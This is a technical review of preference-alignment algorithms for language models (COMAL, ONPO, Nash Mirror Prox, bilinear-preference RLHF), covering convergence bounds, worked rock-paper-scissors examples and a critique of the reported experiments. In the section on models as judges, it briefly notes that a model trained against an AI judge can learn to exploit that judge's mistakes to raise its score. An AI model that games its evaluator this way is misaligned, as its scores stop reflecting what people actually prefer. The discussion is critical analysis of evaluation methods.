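Self-play with mirror descent brings the average of all the policies close to a von Neumann winner. The regret bound doesn't cover the final policy, which is the one developers usually deploy. Deploying the average instead would mean keeping every version of the model in service. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026) call this inefficient in *COMAL*, and in the 2024 version they wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had done it.

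Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* that averaging is practical, because training often takes only about three rounds and a mixture of three models is manageable. But their bound on the average policy's duality gap guarantees nothing after three rounds. The bound after T rounds is 4√(D/T), where D is the largest KL divergence between any policy and the starting one. With two or more possible responses, D is at least ln 2, so the bound for T = 3 is at least 1.9, while the gap can never exceed 1.

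*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) bounds regret by the duality gaps of the individual policies:

Regret ≤ ½ Σ gap(πₜ).

If every policy a learner produces has a small gap, its regret is low, but it can have low regret even when each of its policies is easy to beat.

### Exponential weights in rock-paper-scissors

Suppose that paper always beats rock, scissors always beats paper and rock always beats scissors. The only von Neumann winner plays each with probability one third. A learner starts at 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 and runs exponential weights against its own current policy, with a step size of 4 to make the movement visible. Against the starting policy, paper wins 62.5 per cent of its duels, rock 50 per cent and scissors 37.5 per cent, so the first update favours paper:

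| Updates | Rock | Paper | Scissors | KL distance from the equilibrium | Win rate of the strongest opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.057 | 62.5% (paper) |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.118 | 66.4% (paper) |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.262 | 69.8% (scissors) |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.427 | 83.0% (scissors) |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.712 | 70.5% (scissors) |

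The policy chases whatever beats it, from rock to paper to scissors, and each update takes it further from the equilibrium. Smaller steps don't cure this. For the equilibrium π\*, the exponential-weights formula gives

KL(π\* ‖ πₜ₊₁) − KL(π\* ‖ πₜ) = ln Σ πₜ(a) e^(η q(a, πₜ)) − η q(π\*, πₜ).

In this game π\* wins half its duels against any policy, so the last term is η/2. The logarithm is at least η times the average win rate of πₜ against itself. That win rate is one half, so the logarithm is at least η/2, and the distance never shrinks at any step size. A smaller step only slows the drift, whose rate is roughly proportional to η². With suitably small steps, the average policy still approaches the equilibrium because the policy overuses each option in turn.

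The learner responds to its old policy, so its response is out of date once the policy changes. The methods that follow all use actual or estimated win rates against the next policy.

### COMAL: a series of penalized games

Suppose the learner could find a policy π′ that is the mirror step from the reference policy ρ computed with win rates against π′ itself:

π′(a) ∝ ρ(a) e^(q(a, π′)/β).

This is the equation for the solution of the penalized game, which mirror descent can solve. The calculation used for rock-paper-scissors now gives a different sign:

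KL(π\* ‖ π′) − KL(π\* ‖ ρ) = [½ − q(π\*, π′)]/β − KL(π′ ‖ ρ).

A von Neumann winner beats any policy with probability at least one half, so the bracketed term can't be positive, and the distance falls by at least KL(π′ ‖ ρ). COMAL repeats this step by solving the penalized game, making the solution the new reference policy, and solving again. The penalty's weight can stay fixed because each round measures the penalty from the new reference policy.

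Liu and colleagues test the idea on three responses with a cycle. The second beats the first 90 per cent of the time, the third beats the second 90 per cent, and the first beats the third 80 per cent. The von Neumann winner gives them probabilities of 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. With their starting policy of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and their penalty of β = 0.1, solving each game exactly produces:

| Games solved | Policy | KL distance from the von Neumann winner | Win rate of the strongest opponent |
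|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200, 0.500, 0.300 | 0.122 | 64.0% |
| 1 | 0.275, 0.280, 0.445 | 0.021 | 52.9% |
| 2 | 0.359, 0.239, 0.402 | 0.004 | 52.5% |
| 3 | 0.380, 0.258, 0.362 | 0.0008 | 50.7% |

INPO keeps its reference policy fixed and stops after the first game. In the experiment, repeated DPO jumped between policies that each gave one response almost every time, while SPPO and iterative IPO spiralled outwards. IPO fits a policy directly to wins and losses without assuming Bradley–Terry, and repeating it from the latest policy amounts to exponential weights when data are unlimited. Only COMAL reached the von Neumann winner. It used just 25 mirror steps per game and a step size of 0.3, above the theorem's limit of 0.196 for the inner games.

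By that theorem, each mirror step multiplies the distance to the penalized solution by at most 1 − ηβ/2, provided η ≤ β/(β² + ½). For the whole series of games, Liu and colleagues prove that the final policy converges to a von Neumann winner, but they give no rate. The learner may solve each game approximately, as long as its error in game t shrinks like 1/t⁴, which takes a number of mirror steps proportional to log t. Solving a single game with a tiny penalty comes within ε of a von Neumann winner in about 1/ε² steps, up to logarithmic factors.

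Liu and colleagues also assume that some von Neumann winner gives positive probability to every response the starting policy can produce. They call this assumption mild, and it is milder than INPO's assumption of bounded log probabilities, but it excludes any prompt with a Condorcet winner, where the von Neumann winner always gives the same response. Because a language model gives some probability to every string of tokens, the assumption would require even gibberish to win half its duels against the von Neumann winner. Without the assumption, the distance still can't grow, but the proof doesn't show that it reaches zero.

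### Optimistic mirror descent

Solving a whole game for every change of reference takes many updates. Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization (ONPO), by the team that designed INPO, estimates the next win rates by extrapolation instead:

πₜ₊₁(a) ∝ πₜ(a) e^(η[2q(a, πₜ) − q(a, πₜ₋₁)]).

If the win rate of scissors has risen from 46 to 70 per cent, the learner acts as if it were already 94 per cent. The original form of the algorithm keeps an auxiliary policy and takes two steps per round. One step updates the auxiliary policy with the latest win rates, and the other uses the same win rates as a forecast for the next round.

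The extrapolation makes the policy spiral toward the equilibrium instead of away from it. Near the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, with a step size of 1, exponential weights increases the policy's distance from equilibrium by about 4 per cent per round, while the optimistic version reduces it by about 5 per cent.

It also improves the bound for the average policy. The regret of optimistic mirror descent against any policy is at most

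D/η + η Σ ‖rₜ − rₜ₋₁‖² − (1/4η) Σ ‖πₜ − πₜ₋₁‖²,

where rₜ lists every response's win rate against πₜ. The first norm is the largest change in any win rate, and the second is the sum of the absolute changes in probability. In self-play the win rates move only because the policy does, so the first norm never exceeds the second. With η ≤ ½ the sums cancel, and the regret stays bounded however long training lasts. The duality gap of the average policy is then of order 1/T instead of 1/√T.

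Zhang and colleagues state this bound as 4√D/T, but their proof uses a step size of ½, which gives 4D/T when D is above 1. If D is 100, the corrected bound after 10,000 rounds is 0.04, still a tenth of the 0.4 for ordinary mirror descent. After five rounds, the length of their longest experiment, the corrected bound is 80, which is too large to guarantee anything.

The result for the final policy is adapted from a 2020 theorem by Wei and others. If the von Neumann winner is unique and η ≤ 1/8, then KL(π\* ‖ πₜ) is at most a constant times C⁻ᵗ for some C > 1. This is a linear rate, meaning that the distance shrinks by at least a fixed proportion per round in the long run. But C depends on the game and can be very close to 1. Even in rock-paper-scissors, halving the deviation takes about 1,060 rounds with a step size of 1/8. The winner may also not be unique. For example, two copies of the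 same best answer can share their probability in any proportion.

ONPO has no penalty for departing from the reference policy. In the February 2025 version of *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, Zhang and colleagues explain that with such a penalty the change in gradient also contains ln(πₜ(a)/πₜ₋₁(a)). This term can be large for a rare response even when the policy as a whole has hardly moved, so the cancellation fails. They consider the penalty unnecessary because each update already stays near the last policy. This argument is only partly convincing, since many small moves in one direction can still take the policy far from where it started.

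### Nash Mirror Prox

Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Nash Learning from Human Feedback via Mirror Prox*, keep the penalty towards the reference policy in both steps of each round. The learner first takes a trial step from πₜ to estimate the next policy, using win rates against πₜ. It then returns to πₜ and takes the real step, using win rates against the trial policy.

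The effect appears even without the penalty. In rock-paper-scissors, from the same starting point as before and with a step size of 2, an ordinary update increases the KL distance from 0.057 to 0.072. Using that update as a trial step before taking the actual step reduces the distance to 0.045.

If β is at most ½ and the learner starts from the reference policy, the final policy after T rounds satisfies

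KL(π\* ‖ π_T) ≤ (1 + 2β)^(−T)/(2β),

where π\* solves the penalized game. Each round evaluates the win rates twice. Tiapkin and colleagues compare this with earlier rates for N evaluations. The last column applies each rate to the penalty from the Nash-MD experiment, β = 0.008, and ignores constants:

| Method | Rate for the KL distance | Evaluations to reach 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD and INPO | 1/(β²N) | 156,000 |
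| Magnetic Mirror Descent | (1 + β²)^(−N)/β | 111,000 |
| Extragradient Preference Optimization, 3 responses | (1 − β/(1 + β + 2K))^N | 2,000 |
| Extragradient Preference Optimization, 1,000 responses | the same | 576,000 |
| Nash Mirror Prox | (1 + 2β)^(−N/2)/β | 900 |

This result is a big improvement, and it doesn't include K, the number of possible responses. Extragradient Preference Optimization, a 2025 method based on the same two-step idea, converges more slowly as K grows.

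The bound again depends on K, the number of possible responses, but logarithmically, when the goal is a von Neumann winner of the game without a penalty. The learner uses a tiny β and a uniform reference policy, and needs about (8 ln K/ε) ln(8 ln K/ε) rounds to win at least ½ − ε of its duels against any opponent. For ε = 0.05, that is about 900 rounds with three responses and 2.1 million with the 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. Starting training from a uniform distribution over strings of tokens would also be hopeless. Tiapkin and colleagues suggest a reference policy that is uniform only over the responses a von Neumann winner uses, but nobody knows those in advance.

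The version for language models replaces the exact steps with policy gradients and uses a moving average of the network's parameters to imitate the two-step structure. Its reported performance is competitive, a weaker claim than the theoretical comparison might suggest.

### Conversations and images

Wu, Viano and others applied optimistic updates to multi-step generation in *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* (2025). A Markov game is a Markov decision process with two players. Zhang and colleagues describe the approach as an actor-critic method, in which a second network estimates the long-run values that guide the policy. They also sketch a multi-turn version of ONPO that uses the same Q-function as MTPO, but they did not test it because estimating Q with policy gradients is noisy and takes a lot of computation.

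*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies self-play to diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise over many steps. Because the judge sees only the finished images, the paper assumes that a preference between two denoising sequences depends only on those images. A greedy learner would replace its policy in each round with the best response to the current one. In rock-paper-scissors, such a learner with a weak penalty would cycle through paper, scissors and rock forever, and its regret could grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper therefore uses a mirror-descent update that also penalizes moving away from the current policy.

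### Single votes instead of exact win rates

All the rates above assume that the learner knows the exact win rate of every response. Tiapkin and colleagues measure progress in "preference queries", but with exact updates each query must return a full set of win rates rather than one judge's vote. Zhang and colleagues calculate from Hoeffding's inequality that estimating a single response's win rate to within 0.1 takes more than 100 comparisons. Noise also prevents linear convergence, because with a constant step size the policy keeps fluctuating around the solution.

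Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, do count votes. They describe each response by d known features φ and assume that

P(a beats b) = σ(φ(a)ᵀ Θ φ(b)).

The unknown matrix Θ satisfies Θᵀ = −Θ, so every response ties with itself. Two features are enough to represent cyclic preferences. If three responses are placed at equal angles on a circle of radius 1, and the off-diagonal entries of Θ are 1 and −1, then under a logistic link each response beats the next one around the circle 70.4 per cent of the time. The same matrix reproduces the Bradley–Terry model if a response's two features are its reward and the constant 1, because the expression inside the logistic function σ becomes r(a) − r(b).

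In the greedy version of the method, the learner fits Θ to all the votes so far, solves the penalized game for the fitted Θ, and uses the solution in the next round. Solving the fitted game requires no more votes because every win rate in it is known. A fast exact-gradient method such as Nash Mirror Prox could be useful for this step.

The regret is best-response regret in the penalized game, so each round adds the policy's shortfall against its strongest opponent. Low regret therefore means the policies are good individually in most rounds, not only when averaged. The learner avoids cycling because it solves a game in every round instead of taking one step in it.

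As with a fitted reward, the penalty makes this shortfall proportional to the square of the estimation error. Let e be the typical error in Θφ for the responses the policy produces, and X the shortfall. To first order, X is at most a multiple of e times the distance between the learner's policy and its strongest opponent. The penalty makes the game strongly convex, which limits that distance to a multiple of √(X/β). So X is at most of order e√(X/β), and dividing by √X and squaring gives X of order e²/β. With a KL penalty and a logistic link, the theorem gives

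X ≤ ¼ min{ (1 + 1/(2β)) e², e + ½e² }.

Without a penalty, only the second expression remains. For β = 0.1, reducing e from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the first expression from 0.015 to 0.00015, but the second only from 0.026 to 0.0025. With the weaker penalty used in the INPO experiments (β = 0.0025), the first expression is smaller only when e is below about 0.005.

Earlier proofs of fast rates used the closed-form solution that exists only for KL penalties. Lee and colleagues need only strong convexity, so their result extends to other penalties, including some that encourage more varied responses. For the greedy method the regret is at most of order

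d⁴(log T)²/(βC) or d²√(T/C), whichever is smaller,

up to logarithmic factors, where C measures how well the available responses cover the directions of the feature space. If Θ has low rank, 2r, a method that explores first and then commits has regret of order √(rT/β)/C². This avoids the explicit powers of d at the cost of a larger power of 1/C.

For d = 10 and β = C = 0.1, ignoring constants, the logarithmic rate becomes smaller than the √T rate only after about eight trillion rounds. After a million rounds, the logarithmic rate gives 190 million, while the √T rate gives 316,000.

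### Do the language-model gains come from convergence?

Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on prompts from UltraFeedback for 18 rounds, about 100 hours per method on eight GPUs. The judge was an equal mixture of two Bradley–Terry reward models, meant to represent annotators with different tastes. The same judge then compared the trained models on the AlpacaEval prompts. COMAL, with INPO as the solver for each game, won these shares of its comparisons:

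| Opponent | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90.4% | 90.7% |
| DPO | 78.6% | 79.5% |
| INPO | 64.2% | 57.9% |
| Iterative IPO | 60.2% | 56.9% |

With 805 prompts the sampling error is about 3.5 percentage points, so these wins aren't due to the choice of prompts. But they can't come from escaping cycles either, because this judge's preferences contain none. An equal mixture of two reward models prefers a to b when σ(x) + σ(y) > 1, where x and y are a's reward minus b's under each model. This is equivalent to x + y > 0, so the judge always favours the response with the higher total reward. Liu and colleagues give an example where a mixture of two reward models produces a cycle, but it weights the models 60 and 40 per cent rather than equally.

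Unless there are ties, each prompt therefore has a single best response in any finite list. Plain exponential weights with small enough steps would also converge to it, and the full-support assumption of COMAL's theorem fails. The step sizes also far exceed the theorem's limit, which is about 0.0013 for the penalty used. In the first six rounds, η was 500.

Differences in step size also weaken the Llama comparison. COMAL switched to smaller steps after six rounds, whereas the rival methods used either large steps throughout and deteriorated after round six, or small steps throughout and improved less. Iterative IPO might have done as well with COMAL's schedule. The Qwen runs are cleaner because all the methods used the same step size. In those runs, COMAL differs from INPO mainly in resetting its reference policy every six rounds, so the 57.9 per cent is reasonable evidence for the reset.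 It doesn't establish that convergence to a von Neumann winner is the reason, because a fixed reference policy also keeps the model from reaching a single best response.

A smaller experiment suggests that part of COMAL's benefit is stability late in training. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B for up to 42 rounds with a different judge, a model that compares two responses directly. COMAL won 56.8 per cent of comparisons with the final INPO model but only 51.3 per cent with the best INPO model from any round, too small a lead to show that COMAL is better. Developers who save their intermediate models and pick the best one would get most of the benefit without COMAL. Resetting the reference policy is already common practice. Liu and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1's developers did so every 400 steps.

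Zhang and colleagues tested ONPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct for three rounds and on a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B for five. As in the INPO experiments, a preference model chose the winners during training and GPT-4 judged the results. Alongside AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard they used MT-Bench, which gives an average mark out of ten on 80 multi-turn questions:

| Starting model | Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
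|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | INPO | 35.3% | 25.3% | 7.46 |
| Mistral | ONPO | 42.8% | 29.7% | 7.68 |
| Llama | INPO | 44.2% | 37.0% | 8.28 |
| Llama | ONPO | 48.6% | 36.4% | 8.40 |

ONPO scores clearly higher than the baselines on AlpacaEval, but the results don't include repeated runs or error bars. The step size was 100, which is 800 times the limit for convergence of the final policy. ONPO also trains two policies per round on the same comparisons, for three passes through the data in total. The baselines used the same prompts and number of rounds, but the paper doesn't mention matching the amount of training.

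An ablation could settle much of this. If one multiplies out ONPO's updates, the policy after three rounds is

π₁(a) e^(η[r₁(a) + r₂(a) + 2r₃(a)]),

rescaled to sum to 1. Ordinary exponential weights would have the same formula without the 2. Over so few rounds, optimism therefore amounts to counting the last batch of comparisons twice, apart from its effect on which responses the learner samples. The natural control is INPO with an extra pass over the last batch, and Zhang and colleagues don't report one. They did vary ONPO's step size from about 67 to 200 on Mistral, and it beat the baselines throughout, so its advantage probably doesn't depend on one lucky setting.

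### Models as judges

Neither team used human judges. Using one judge for both training and testing, as in the main COMAL experiment, has a real advantage, because it reveals how well each algorithm optimizes the preferences it trains on. It can't reveal whether people would agree, and a model that learns to exploit the judge's mistakes gets a higher score for it. When GPT-4 judged the same models, COMAL's lead mostly disappeared:

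| Method | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative IPO | 50.6% | 43.8% | 42.9% | 64.5% |
| INPO | 51.6% | 41.0% | 39.8% | 62.2% |
| COMAL | 53.5% | 41.3% | 42.2% | 63.0% |

Iterative IPO leads in three of the four comparisons, even though exponential weights, its idealized form, diverges in a cyclic game. Liu and colleagues reply, correctly, that Arena-Hard compares every model with one fixed opponent, which isn't what COMAL optimizes. A von Neumann winner wins at least half the time in expectation against any opponent, but another policy may well beat a particular opponent more often. The same objection applies to AlpacaEval, and therefore to ONPO's best results.

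Zhang and colleagues defend AlpacaEval by citing its 0.98 correlation with the rankings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous models. This correlation across very different models is useful evidence that the benchmark tracks human preference in general, but it is weaker evidence that the benchmark does so for two versions of the same model a few points apart, particularly when an AI judge chose the training data for both.

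A better test of convergence would freeze the final policy and train a new opponent to beat it. The theorems concern how exploitable the policy is, and the opponent's win rate would give a lower bound on that. Neither the COMAL nor the ONPO experiments include such an opponent. The test would provide evidence about human preference only if people judged the comparisons, on prompts where their pooled choices form cycles.
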